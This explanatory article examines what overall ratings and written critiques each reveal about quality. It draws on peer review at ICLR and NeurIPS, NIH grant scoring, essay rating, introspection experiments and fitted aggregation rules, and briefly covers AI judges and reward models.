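# Overall ratings and written critiques: what each tells us about quality

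## What a rating and a written critique each record

People who judge essays, research papers, grant applications, medical care or the answers of AI systems usually record both a verdict and their reasons for it. The verdict is most often a number, and the reasons are written as prose or as ratings of separate aspects. The two overlap, since a rater who lists serious faults tends to give a low number, but a reader cannot simply work out one from the other.

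Suppose two reviewers read the same paper for a machine-learning conference. Both write that the experiments use weak baselines (the older methods that a new one has to beat), that a key proof skips a step, and that the introduction oversells the result. One reviewer gives the paper 4 out of 10, and the other gives it 7. On the ten-point scale that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) used in 2021, a 4 meant rejection and a 7 meant a good paper to accept (Wen, 2026, *Decoupling Scores and Text*). An editor who read only the critiques would think the reviewers agreed.

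### The forms an evaluation takes

An overall score is one number a rater gives to a whole item as a separate judgment, without computing it from other scores. A total computed from part-scores can't contain any information that the part-scores lack. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has its grant reviewers rate several criteria and also the project's overall impact, and it told them in its *Scoring System and Procedure* that the impact score should not be a numerical average of the other scores.

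A criterion score is a rating of one named aspect of an item. NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, defines four aspects for its reviewers: quality (in the narrow sense of technical soundness), clarity, significance and originality. Aspects can be hard to rate separately. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) had experts rate critiques of philosophical and political arguments from 0 to 1. The rubric included centrality (how much the argument depends on the claims the critique attacks), strength (how far the critique refutes those claims) and an overall score. On one critique of approval voting, one rater gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave 0.34 and 0.94. Both gave 0.35 overall. The raters had made similar judgments but divided them differently between centrality and strength. This happened so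 often that Cooper and colleagues compare raters only on the product of the two scores.

A written critique gives a rater's reasons by describing the faults and merits they noticed, and it may also include a verdict. If it ends with "I recommend rejection", a separate score will seem to add little because the critique already contains the verdict. *RORA* (2024), a method for evaluating written explanations of answers, addresses the same problem, in which a poor explanation can look highly informative because it restates the answer. Critiques that don't state a verdict still partly reveal it. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) found that overall ratings in ICLR reviews rise with the length of the strengths section and fall with the length of the weaknesses section.

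Criterion scores, marked errors and listed points together make up the itemized reasons for a judgment. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that sets in advance what a rater should look for. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) prints a rubric for Korean essays with 16 criteria and 100 points, of which 40 go to content, 10 to organization and 50 to expression. The weights settle trade-offs that a rater giving an overall score has to make while grading, but the results can be odd. The printed scale for creativity of content allows only 0 or 10 points, so one yes-or-no judgment decides a quarter of the content mark.

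The simplest form of rating is the pairwise preference label, a record of which of two items a rater judged better. It does not show why the rater preferred that item, how much better it was, or whether either item was good.

### Why the same faults can earn different scores

The reviewers who gave 4 and 7 may have had reasons they did not write down. Their lists contain only faults, and the more generous reviewer may have admired the central idea. Or they may have used the same words to express different beliefs. One may think any competent reader could fill in the missing step of the proof, while the other suspects that the theorem is false. Cooper and colleagues found that large disagreements between their raters came most often from different readings of the texts, or from different standards for how detailed a critique must be to refute something.

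The reviewers may also have had the same reasons and weighed them differently. Carole Lee calls this commensuration bias. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) quotes her as saying that reviewers have to decide how much novelty, significance and soundness count against one another before they can reach a final value. "Bias" is a strong word, because a reviewer who cares more than most about rigor is not making a mistake, but whether a paper is accepted then depends on which reviewer it gets.

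The remaining explanation is noise. The same reviewer might have given a 5 on another day. When the raters in Cooper and colleagues' project discussed gaps of less than 0.3 in the middle of their scale, they sometimes found no concrete reason for them. Noise here also includes habits in using the scale, because two people with identical opinions can give different numbers. *Reliability and Comparability of Peer Review Results* (2013) points out that this does the most damage when somebody ranks items by their ratings. A whole field can share such a habit. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) finds that equal scores do not have the same meaning for acceptance in every research area.

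In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) used 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026 to fit a common rule for turning criterion scores into an overall score. They then compared each reviewer's actual overall score with the one the rule predicted. The median gap was about 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and in 1% of reviews it exceeded 3 points. Some of the gap must come from rounding, because reviewers could give only even numbers while the rule could predict any value. A reviewer who followed the rule exactly could still be a full point away from its prediction. Kitch and Shah call the whole gap commensuration bias, but they acknowledge that a reviewer may have had a valid consideration that none of the criteria covered.

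We can't separate these explanations with only one score from each reviewer for each paper, but more ratings could help. Momentary noise should not recur when a reviewer rates the same paper again, whereas a reviewer's weights and scale habits carry over from paper to paper. An unwritten reason is specific to one paper, and the reviewer may be able to state it if asked.

### The question in terms of information

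Let Q stand for the quality of an item, S for the overall score and C for the critique. The score adds something to the critique when the conditional information I(Q; S | C) is above zero. Its definition is

I(Q; S | C) = H(Q | C) − H(Q | C, S)

where H measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. In words: take a reader who has studied the critique and is still somewhat unsure how good the paper is, and then show that reader the score. The average fall in uncertainty is what the score adds. The critique adds something to the score when I(Q; C | S) is above zero, which is the same calculation for a reader who sees the score first and the critique afterwards. Neither quantity can be negative, and both can be positive at once.

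In this invented example, half of the 100 papers are good. Each paper has a low or high score and a critique that names either a serious fault or only minor ones. The three right-hand columns show how many papers in each group are good under different assumptions.

| Critique | Score | Papers | Good, if the critique suffices | Good, if the score suffices | Good, if both add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
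| Serious fault | Low | 40 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Serious fault | High | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Minor faults | Low | 10 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Minor faults | High | 40 | 32 | 32 | 36 |
| *Bits the score adds to the critique* | | | 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| *Bits the critique adds to the score* | | | 0.18 | 0 | 0.10 |

Where the critique suffices, a paper with a serious fault has a 20% chance of being good whether its score is low or high, so someone who has read the critique can ignore the score. Where both add information, the same paper has a 10% chance with a low score and a 50% chance with a high one. The score and critique agree for 80 of the 100 papers in every column, so we can't work out which is redundant from how often they agree. We also need some measure of Q.

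These formulas assume an ideal reader. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of quantity to test written explanations of an answer. It measures how much more an explanation helps in predicting the answer than an empty explanation that just joins the question and answer into a sentence ("Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator"). Since nobody knows the true probabilities, *REV* measures the information that a given family of models can extract, which may be less than the text contains.

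Wen used more than 30,000 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2025 to predict which papers the conference accepted. Scores alone gave 91% accuracy and review text alone gave 81%, while the best predictor given both reached 87%. The drop from 91% to 87% reflects the predictors and does not show that the reviews were empty, since a perfect predictor could have ignored the text and kept the 91%. Adding reviews to ratings had mixed effects on individual language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 81% to 84% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 84% to 86%, while GPT-5 fell from 86% to 83%, though differences of that size could be due to chance. Reviewers' written reasons probably have the most room to improve predictions for borderline papers with conflicting scores, where accuracy from scores alone drops to around 50%, no better than a coin toss.

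### What "quality" stands for

Wen's Q is the conference's decision, which gives scores an advantage because the people who decide look at them. Accepting every paper with an average score above 5.8 reproduces the decision 90.65% of the time. Wen also counts papers withdrawn after review as rejections, and authors presumably withdraw more often after seeing low scores. A different Q could give a different answer, and three kinds come up often in research on evaluation.

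Q can be the rater's own considered preference, meaning what they would conclude after more thought. A first score is an imperfect record even of that. In a test on 52 critiques, Cooper and colleagues compared ratings with the group's average after long discussion. On a combined measure of the rubric's scores, their main rater's first ratings were 0.123 away from that average. After she double-checked them, but before she saw her colleagues' ratings, they were 0.077 away. The average includes other people's opinions, so it only approximates her own considered view. Under this meaning of Q, a reviewer's personal weights and unspoken tastes count as information because they are part of the preference.

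If Q is the agreement of other raters, a taste that nobody else shares counts as noise. In 2014 NeurIPS sent 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, attribute about half of the variance in that year's reviewer scores to subjective opinion. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, ran a variant of the experiment in 2021 and estimated that a fresh round of reviewing would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Raters may agree more about written reasons than about verdicts, because a second reader can check whether a proof lacks the step that a critique says is missing. Cooper and colleagues report one case in which raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was but held opposite views on whether its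 conclusion was correct.

Q can also be an outcome observed later, such as a patient's recovery or a paper's citations. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between accepted papers' scores and their later citations. This is limited evidence against scores, because acceptance already favors papers with high scores, so the comparison cannot show whether scores separate good papers from bad ones in the whole pool. Citations also reflect a topic's popularity as well as a paper's merit.

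Suppose the reviewer who gave a 7 did so because they liked the topic. The 7 is then evidence of that reviewer's preference. It predicts other reviewers' opinions only if they also like the topic, and citations only if the wider field does. We can't say whether the score adds anything to the three listed faults until we specify which Q we mean.

### Required and optional scores

A reviewer can write down three faults and two merits without deciding whether the merits outweigh the faults. Requiring an overall score makes the reviewer decide, so it can produce a judgment that did not exist before. NIH (2025) training for grant reviewers also restricts how they reach that score. The score for a project's importance limits its overall impact score, so excellent methods cannot make up for moderate importance. Reviewers must also explain in writing how they arrived at the overall score, so the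 critique records some of the weighing.

The evidence that requiring a score helps is indirect. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) observes that the custom of giving an overall evaluation rests mostly on editorial policy and general best practice, with little empirical study behind it. The closest comparison is with opinion surveys, where researchers have long argued about whether to let people answer "no opinion". *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analyzed nine experiments in three household surveys. People with less education and people who put little effort into their answers were most drawn to the option, and more people chose it late in the questionnaire. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time. This suggests that some people use an opt-out to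 avoid forming a judgment they could have formed.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this again by surveying 4,810 Americans online and reached a more qualified conclusion. Requiring an answer made little difference to the balance of opinion on familiar issues. It mattered more on obscure ones, mainly for people who knew little about politics, and people without a "don't know" option were less sure of their answers. One respondent wrote to complain that an answer on the federal estate tax was invalid because the survey had forced it.

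A required score probably draws out a real judgment from a reviewer who has read the paper closely, as a survey question does from an informed respondent. A reviewer working far outside their field is more like the person with no view on the estate tax, and their guess looks the same on the form as a real judgment. ICLR collects a confidence rating with each score, which gives readers some chance of telling the two apart. Optional scores have a different weakness because their average describes only the raters who chose to give one.

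### The same forms in language-model work

Developers of language models use all of these forms. They use pairwise preference labels mainly to train reward models, which learn to predict human evaluations and then help train another model. Rubrics are common in training and benchmarks for tasks without a single right answer, such as medical advice or long reports. Written critiques help human raters find errors and give a model something specific to revise. Overall scores now often come from AI judges, language models that score, compare or critique outputs. Cooper and colleagues test whether such judges put pairs of critiques in the same order as human raters do, and how close the judges' individual scores come to the human ones. They keep the second test because a judge can order two critiques correctly and still be wrong about whether either is strong.

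## What raters leave out when they write down their reasons

If the reviewer who gave the paper a 7 admired its central idea, that admiration affected the score but didn't appear in the critique. To write down a reason, a rater has to notice a feature of the item, recognize that it affected the judgment, find words for it and decide that it belongs in the critique. Reasons can be lost at any of these steps, and only some of the lost ones affect the score.

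### Faults, merits and silence

CanTEST is a Canadian test of English for university admission and professional licensing. Candidates write an essay of about 300 words, and trained raters give it one overall score using a rubric with four categories: accuracy, range of language, organization, and how well the essay conveys its message. Raters must also use a comment sheet to note the features that influenced their score. Hall and Sheyholislami (2013), in *Using Appraisal Theory to Understand Rater Values*, analyzed the sheets that three raters filled in for the same sixteen essays. The sheets held 567 comments under the printed headings.

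Negative comments outnumbered positive ones almost three to one. Hall and Sheyholislami suggest that people who rate against a standard naturally look for departures from it. The comment sheet also encouraged fault-finding, because its headings mentioned "errors" and "wrong forms" but seldom strengths. The balance of comments partly reflected quality. Essays below the score needed for admission received at least two negative comments for each positive one, while those at or above it ranged from two negatives per positive to three positives per negative. Because these ranges meet at two to one, a reader with only the comment sheet could not always tell whether an essay had passed.

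Raters also write little about things that are as they should be. The heading for whether the essay was on topic drew the fewest comments, partly because it only needed a yes or no. An essay that answers the question also gives a rater little to remark on. Clinicians behave similarly when they rate notes written by AI. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) examined medical notes that software had drafted from recorded consultations. Clinicians had rated the notes from 1 to 5 and could add a comment. Of the 516 notes with the top rating, 484 had no comment.

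What raters leave out also depends on who will read their comments. A peer reviewer writes for the authors as well as the editor, and may not want to tell them that their paper is dull or that they seem not to understand their own method. A low score lets the reviewer act on that opinion without stating it. CanTEST raters write for a fellow rater and the test's administrators, and they can be blunt. One suspected that a candidate had assembled an essay from memorized test-preparation phrases, and wrote that it was hard to tell what he could do "outside of the template". She scored the essay much lower than the other two raters. The rubric had no category for this suspicion, so a rater who felt bound by the official criteria might have given the same score and left out the reason.

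### Why criteria set in advance fall short

Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that rubrics can only partly reduce such omissions. Universities grade by separate criteria to make grading more objective and more open to students. In Sadler's view, these schemes do not capture the full complexity of a judgment that involves many qualities at once, and they can distort grades. He identifies six anomalies in how assessors grade and concludes that explicit grading models have a weaker theoretical basis than people commonly suppose.

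Part of the difficulty is that people have to write the criteria before they see the work. They can include qualities that mattered in past essays, but they can't anticipate every strength or weakness of the next one. Adding criteria helps only up to a point, because raters need a document short enough to use.

The CanTEST comments show raters going beyond the wording of a short rubric. None of its descriptors mentioned spelling, yet all three raters criticized the spelling of one low-scoring essay, and one called it the "BIGGEST PROB." They probably treated spelling as part of the effort needed to understand the text, which the rubric did cover. The comment sheet and training manual also mentioned spelling, so this was hardly a private standard. The comments on risk-taking more clearly reflect an outside influence. Two raters remarked that some writers took risks, without making clear whether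 they approved, and both raters had trained for another English test that used the term in its criteria.

Hall and Sheyholislami conclude that features outside the rubric influenced the scores. This is plausible, since raters were asked to record what had influenced them, but a comment only proves that a rater noticed something. One rater wrote "SHORT" in capitals about an essay but gave it the same score as her colleagues. The study had three raters, sixteen essays and no experiment, so it can't establish which scores would have changed without a given feature. Raters may also have formed an overall impression first and then looked for features to support it.

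That last possibility would help explain the other comments on the same essay. One rater called its use of articles ("a" and "the") strong, while another noted missing articles. One praised its complex sentences, another found them confusing, and a third wrote that the candidate kept to short ones. All three gave it the same score. Hall and Sheyholislami suggest that the raters shared a sense of its overall quality that none had put into words. The raters could have agreed on one essay by luck, but if Hall and Sheyholislami are right, an editor comparing only the written reasons would have seen disagreement and missed the judgment the raters shared.

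### Causes that raters misidentify

In these examples, the rater could have known the reason without writing it down. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson went further in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), arguing that people often can't report what caused their judgments and that the causes they do report may have had no effect.

In one study, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained why. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked directly.

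People made the opposite mistake about a passage in John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* where a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students different versions of the passage, some without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it increased the emotional impact.

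Another of their experiments is more relevant to evaluation forms. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version found these features attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students in the cold group said that the irritating features had made them like him less, but the experiment showed that their dislike had affected how they judged the features. Similarly, a reviewer who dislikes a paper might rate its clarity low as a result, then give poor clarity as a reason for the low overall score. The clarity score would look like independent evidence of the paper's quality, even though it partly reflected the reviewer's overall dislike.

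Nisbett and Wilson think that when people are asked why they made a judgment, they answer by considering what would plausibly cause a judgment like theirs. People who only read a description of the experiments made much the same guesses as the participants. If raters come up with reasons this way, they will mostly write down the conventional reasons for liking or disliking that kind of item and leave out the unusual ones.

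People can also give plausible reasons for a choice they did not make. *Magic at the marketplace* (2010) describes a supermarket tasting where shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then explained their choice while sampling it again. The experimenters had secretly switched the contents of the containers, but shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. In the other trials, they explained their preference while sampling the product they had turned down.

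These experiments have limits as evidence about reviewers. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The stocking task was also unusual because the pairs were identical, so shoppers had no real difference in quality to report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the study tested whether people knew the causes of their decision-making, not whether they were aware of the decision-making itself. This objection matters for theories of introspection, but it matters less to readers of a critique, who usually want to know what caused the rater's judgment.

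People report their reasons much more accurately when they already know which features might have counted. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had Americans make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers calculated the correlation (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship) between each person's reported weights and the weights that best fitted their choices. It averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a repeat with new sets of choices. For choices between films, it was 0.57.

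About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these participants, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also paid other people to infer the participants' weights after seeing all their choices. These observers were less accurate, and their average correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So the participants seem to have known something about their own choices that outsiders could not infer. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44 for participants in the home studies.

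This is good evidence against the idea that people are generally ignorant of their reasons. But the task was easier than reviewing, because participants knew exactly which nine attributes varied and were instructed from the start to pay attention to how they chose. An essay rater has to discover the relevant features while reading. A rater can probably say how much clarity counted if the form has a question about it, but may still not realize that the essay's place in the pile affected the rating.

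### How giving reasons can change the verdict

Writing down reasons can also change the judgment they are supposed to explain. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams. Half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The control group wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The control group's ratings correlated at 0.55 with trained experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for the students who analyzed their reasons.

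In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler propose that analyzing reasons can draw attention to criteria that are poor guides to quality, which then shape the choice. They also propose that evaluating many attributes can make judgments more moderate, so that the options seem more alike. A review form with a long list of criteria might also make options seem more alike, even when each criterion is sensible.

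A later experiment on judging teachers points the same way. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks describe it in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Nalini Ambady showed people brief clips of teachers and asked how effective each teacher was. One group spent a minute after each clip listing reasons for their rating. This group was much less accurate than people who rated immediately, people who counted backward by nines while watching, and people who simply waited a minute. The waiting group's result shows that the delay alone did not reduce accuracy.

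Newell and Shanks are nevertheless wary of the popular lesson that too much thinking is bad. Most of the students who gave reasons in the jam study did so only after tasting all five jams, so they may have mixed up their memories of the tastes. Five students in an early version gave reasons right after each jam and agreed better with the experts, but five people are too few to settle the matter. Newell and Shanks also point out that very few studies show people making objectively worse choices after giving reasons, rather than choices that are less like someone else's. Disagreeing with the experts is not an error if quality means the rater's own considered preference.

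Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) similarly concede that an attitude changed by reflection is not necessarily worse. They expect reflection to change attitudes mainly when people know little about what they are judging, when their initial feelings and beliefs conflict, or when a contrary reason happens to come to mind. An experienced reviewer would therefore be less susceptible than a student tasting jam, but more susceptible when working outside their field.

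The effect also depends on the task. *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) reports a laboratory study that measured the quality of judgments objectively and found that explicit reasoning made people worse at an "intuitive" task and better at an "analytic" one. Reviewing often involves both kinds of task. Checking whether a proof skips a step is analytic, and a reviewer who has to write out the objection may discover that the step is fine. Judging whether an essay reads well is closer to intuitive. Requiring reviewers to justify every rating could therefore make their scores more accurate on some criteria and less accurate on others.

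In the jam study, the students who gave reasons went on to give ratings that closely matched the liking expressed in those reasons. Newell and Shanks take this as a sign that the students were being consistent, perhaps because they thought the experimenters would check. It also means that their ratings added little to their reasons. The control group's ratings contained information about the experts' ranking that was almost absent from the ratings of students who gave reasons first.

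### What comments keep and ratings lose

Written reasons can distinguish more combinations of faults than a score can. If an item can have any combination of five faults, there are 32 possibilities, and a ten-point scale can distinguish at most ten of them. A low score may therefore show that something is wrong without showing which faults are present.

Gupta and colleagues looked for this loss in 1,446 rated clinical notes from one company's software. AI judges measured how often each note contained particular defects, such as omitting a fact the doctor and patient had discussed or including a statement the conversation did not support. The judges did not see the clinicians' ratings or comments. Each note's overall defect score was the average of its rates for six kinds of defect. The mean score fell at every step from a rating of 1 to a rating of 5. The correlation between score and rating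 was weak (−0.15), but it was stronger (−0.30) among the 229 notes whose comments named a specific defect.

For those notes, the researchers also compared the rating with the rate of the defect the clinician had named. Across 249 pairs of notes and named defects, the correlation was +0.01. The rating was weakly related to how defective a note was overall, but apparently unrelated to how common the named defect was.

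The comparison below makes it less certain that the comments contained the information missing from the ratings. It compares notes whose comments named a defect with other notes that had usable comments.

| Defect named in the comment | Notes | Average rate when named | Average rate in other notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted facts | 62 | 27% | 25% |
| Assessment or plan placed in the patient's history | 105 | 10.9% | 10.2% |
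| "History of" used for a current problem | 18 | 63% | 78% |
| Unsupported statements | 23 | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| Several diagnoses under one heading | 41 | 2.4% | 1.5% |

Except for bundled diagnoses, the AI judges didn't find more of a defect in notes where a clinician's comment had named it. The clinicians may have been reacting to one serious omission, which barely changes a rate. Or the judges may have been measuring something other than what the clinicians meant. In a separate test on 40 notes, the judges for misplaced content found only 13% of the sentences that clinicians had marked as misplaced. We therefore can't tell from the near-zero correlation whether the ratings lost the information or the judges never measured it. The ratings were also optional and came from a single site.

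The comment does preserve the subject of the complaint. A clinician who writes that the plan is in the wrong section has told the software's developers what to look at, even if the clinician's impression of how often this happens doesn't match an automated count. CanTEST's developers used comments this way. The sheets showed that raters disagreed about organization, and later discussions with the raters revealed that some of the rubric's wording on organization was vague, so the developers rewrote it. Scores alone could have shown that the raters disagreed, but not that this part of the rubric needed attention.

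Comments also have gaps, because people leave out exceptions they take for granted. Gupta and colleagues moved or inserted sentences so that they appeared in the wrong section of a note, and gave an AI judge only the broad complaint that content was in the wrong section. The judge found every planted sentence, but it also flagged 28 of the 40 original notes. Half of its 64 flags on those notes concerned material, such as family history, that the researchers' more detailed rules explicitly allowed in the patient's history. A clinician complaining to a colleague would not need to spell out this exception.

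### Which gaps an overall score can fill

An overall score can reflect anything that influenced the rater's choice of number, including things left out of the critique, such as admiration for an idea or an impolite suspicion. It can do this only if the rater judges the item as a whole, and not every rater does. One CanTEST rater marked each of the four rubric categories and then wrote a fifth number, presumably their average, even though the instructions called for an overall judgment.

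Illegitimate influences get into the score the same way. If raters favor whatever they see last, as people favored the stockings on the right, they give it a higher score and write down a more respectable reason. An editor who finds a score higher than the critique would suggest can't tell from the two alone whether an unwritten merit or the reading order raised it. Asking the rater could bring out the merit but, given how the stocking choosers answered, would probably not reveal the effect of order. Detecting that effect would require changing the order and seeing whether the scores moved.

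A fault that a rater doesn't notice affects neither the overall rating nor the written critique. Gupta and colleagues had three clinicians check all 1,878 sentences in 40 reference notes against transcripts of the consultations. The clinicians marked 44 sentences as unsupported. An adjudicator then ruled on every disagreement between them and an AI judge, and the count rose to 102. The adjudicator could see the judge's output, which may have raised the count, but the clinicians had almost certainly missed faults even when checking the notes sentence by sentence.

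## How itemized reasons are weighed into an overall score

A reviewer who has noticed every important fault and merit in a paper, and reflected them all in criterion scores, still has to combine those scores into an overall score. The function that does this is the aggregation rule. Some organizations give their raters a written rule. More often the rule exists only in the rater's head, and other people have to infer it from the scores.

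### Three rules and two papers

The most familiar rule is a weighted sum. If x₁ to x_d are an item's scores on d criteria, and w₁ to w_d are weights that add up to 1, then the overall score S is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

This is a compensatory rule, because a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another. The rate of exchange is fixed, so with equal weights, one extra point for novelty always makes up for one point fewer for soundness.

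Under a minimum rule, which economists call a Leontief function, the overall score is the lowest of the weighted criterion scores:

S = min(a₁x₁, a₂x₂, …, a_d x_d)

Nothing can make up for the weakest criterion here. A product rule, or Cobb-Douglas function, lies between the two:

S = x₁^a₁ × x₂^a₂ × … × x_d^a_d

A higher score on one criterion can still make up for a lower score on another, but the gain needed grows as the scores become more uneven. If the exponents add up to 1, S stays on the same scale as the criteria.

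Suppose a reviewer rates two papers from 1 to 5 for novelty and soundness. The first paper gets (4, 2) and the second gets (3, 3). The table applies each rule with equal weights and shows how the first paper would score with one more point on either criterion.

| Rule | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | First paper with more novelty (5, 2) | First paper with more soundness (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
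| Minimum | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Product | 2.83 | 3 | 3.16 | 3.46 |

The papers tie under the weighted sum, and the second paper wins under the other two rules. The rules also differ in which revisions would raise the first paper's score. Under the weighted sum, improving whichever aspect is easier would raise it, while under the minimum rule, improving novelty would have no effect.

The ranking depends on the form of the rule as well as the weights. If novelty has weight w, the weighted sum gives the first paper 2 + 2w, so it beats the second paper whenever w is above 0.5. The product rule gives it 2^(1+w), which exceeds 3 only when w is above about 0.585. Two reviewers who both give novelty a weight of 0.55 would therefore rank the papers in opposite orders if one added and the other multiplied.

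Real raters may use rules other than a weighted sum. Kitch and Shah cite a study of how people would allocate donated kidneys, in which 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or other adjustments that a weighted sum can't represent.

### Inferring the rule from ICLR reviews

Kitch and Shah's analysis of ICLR 2026 reviews, which covered 19,494 submissions, is the most detailed attempt to recover the rule reviewers use to weigh itemized scores into an overall rating. Reviewers scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, and gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

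The method assumes only that the rule is monotonic, meaning that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score if the others stay the same. All three rules above satisfy this. An algorithm then searches for the monotonic function that best fits the reviews, with a penalty for departing from the nearest weighted sum. An infinite penalty forces the result to be a weighted sum, while a penalty of zero allows any monotonic function. Kitch and Shah tried 20 penalties and compared how well each predicted the overall scores in reviews not used for fitting.

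For ICLR 2026, the best penalty was zero, and the weighted sum made the worst predictions of all the settings. One reason is that in a weighted sum, one more point on a given criterion always raises the overall rating by the same amount. In the fitted function, one more point raised the rating by about 0.4 when the paper's other criteria had scores of 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they had scores of 3 or 4.

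A product rule would produce a pattern like this, because it multiplies each score by the others. It also makes sense for judging research, since a new idea is worth more if the experiments supporting it are sound. But Kitch and Shah did not test a product rule on these reviews, and the pattern could have other explanations. Reviewers may treat the step from 6 to 8 as smaller than the step from 2 to 4, in which case equal improvements would add more points near the top of the scale. Some reviewers may also decide on the verdict first and choose criterion scores to match, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students judged a teacher's accent by how much they liked him. The fitted function can't rule this out, because it only describes how the scores go together.

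The weighted sum did worse than the flexible method, but this may not matter much for prediction. In the ICLR reviews from 2023, 2024 and 2025, the flexible method reduced the squared prediction error by 1.8%, 4.5% and 1.8%. None of these differences was statistically significant, which Kitch and Shah attribute to the smaller samples. In 2025 the error was 1.280 for the weighted sum and 1.257 for the flexible method. Any monotonic rule applied to all reviewers would still have left an error of about 1.25, which is a typical miss of about 1.1 points on the ten-point scale. So almost all of the weighted sum's error came from something other than the shape of the common rule, such as reviewers' personal weights, reasons outside the criteria, or noise.

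Kitch and Shah also measured how much each criterion helped to predict the 2026 ratings. They fitted a rule to every subset of the three criteria and averaged the improvement in prediction from adding each one, which is called its Shapley value. Contribution accounted for 47% of the criteria's combined predictive power, followed by soundness and then presentation. This does not mean that 47% of a rating is about contribution. A criterion that reviewers care about can also get a low share because it largely repeats the others.

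Researchers often measure how important each criterion is by fitting a weighted sum and comparing the weights. Kitch and Shah prove that this can be misleading when the evaluator's actual rule isn't a weighted sum. In an invented example, an evaluator approves a design only if it is both novel and feasible, so the two criteria matter equally. Of 50 designs, 10 are both, 30 are only novel and 10 are only feasible. The best-fitting weighted sum (with no constant term) gives novelty a weight of 1/7 and feasibility a weight of 3/7. Feasibility seems three times as important only because more designs were novel but not feasible than feasible but not novel.

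Another of their proofs shows that, for some monotonic rules, even a weighted sum with added transformations and interactions between criteria leaves an error that no amount of data can remove. But the guaranteed error is only about 1/18,000 of the largest possible one. Their simulations are better evidence that fitting a rule of the wrong shape can cause large errors. When artificial raters followed a minimum rule, a weighted sum fitted to 1,000 ratings had more than 13 times the flexible method's error in recovering the rule, but only 1.2 times when fitted to 50 ratings.

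### Hotel guests and AI reviewers

Hotel guests don't seem to give every star equal weight. On Tripadvisor, travelers can give a hotel up to five stars overall and for each of six aspects: value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. Kitch and Shah fitted a rule for the overall rating to 332,349 reviews from 2019. With the other aspects at three stars, raising service from one star to two increased the overall rating a lot, and by more than the same improvement in the other aspects they plotted. Going from four stars to five made almost no difference for any of the plotted aspects.

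Hotel guests punish a bad aspect more than they reward an excellent one. Taking the lowest aspect score as the overall score would give a similar result, since raising one aspect above the others would add nothing. ICLR reviewers, by contrast, gave the most credit for improving papers that were already strong. Perhaps hotel guests mainly want nothing to go wrong, while reviewers for a selective conference look for something exceptional, but the data don't test this explanation.

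In the larger sample, the flexible rule was clearly better than the weighted sum, with a squared prediction error of 0.217 compared with 0.245. Kitch and Shah then subtracted the error that no monotonic rule could have avoided on the same test reviews, about 0.204. That left 0.041 for the weighted sum and 0.013 for the flexible rule, a reduction of 69%. In separate analyses of couples, families and business travelers, the reduction was 54% to 61%. Kitch and Shah conclude that a weighted sum may be good enough for predicting overall scores, but that the flexible method is much better for learning what people care about. The unavoidable error amounts to a typical miss of almost half a star, because guests who gave a hotel the same six ratings often disagreed about the stay as a whole.

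Kitch and Shah used the same method to compare human reviewers with two AI models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70b. They used almost 28,000 reviews from each of these three sources, all of the same ICLR 2024 papers.

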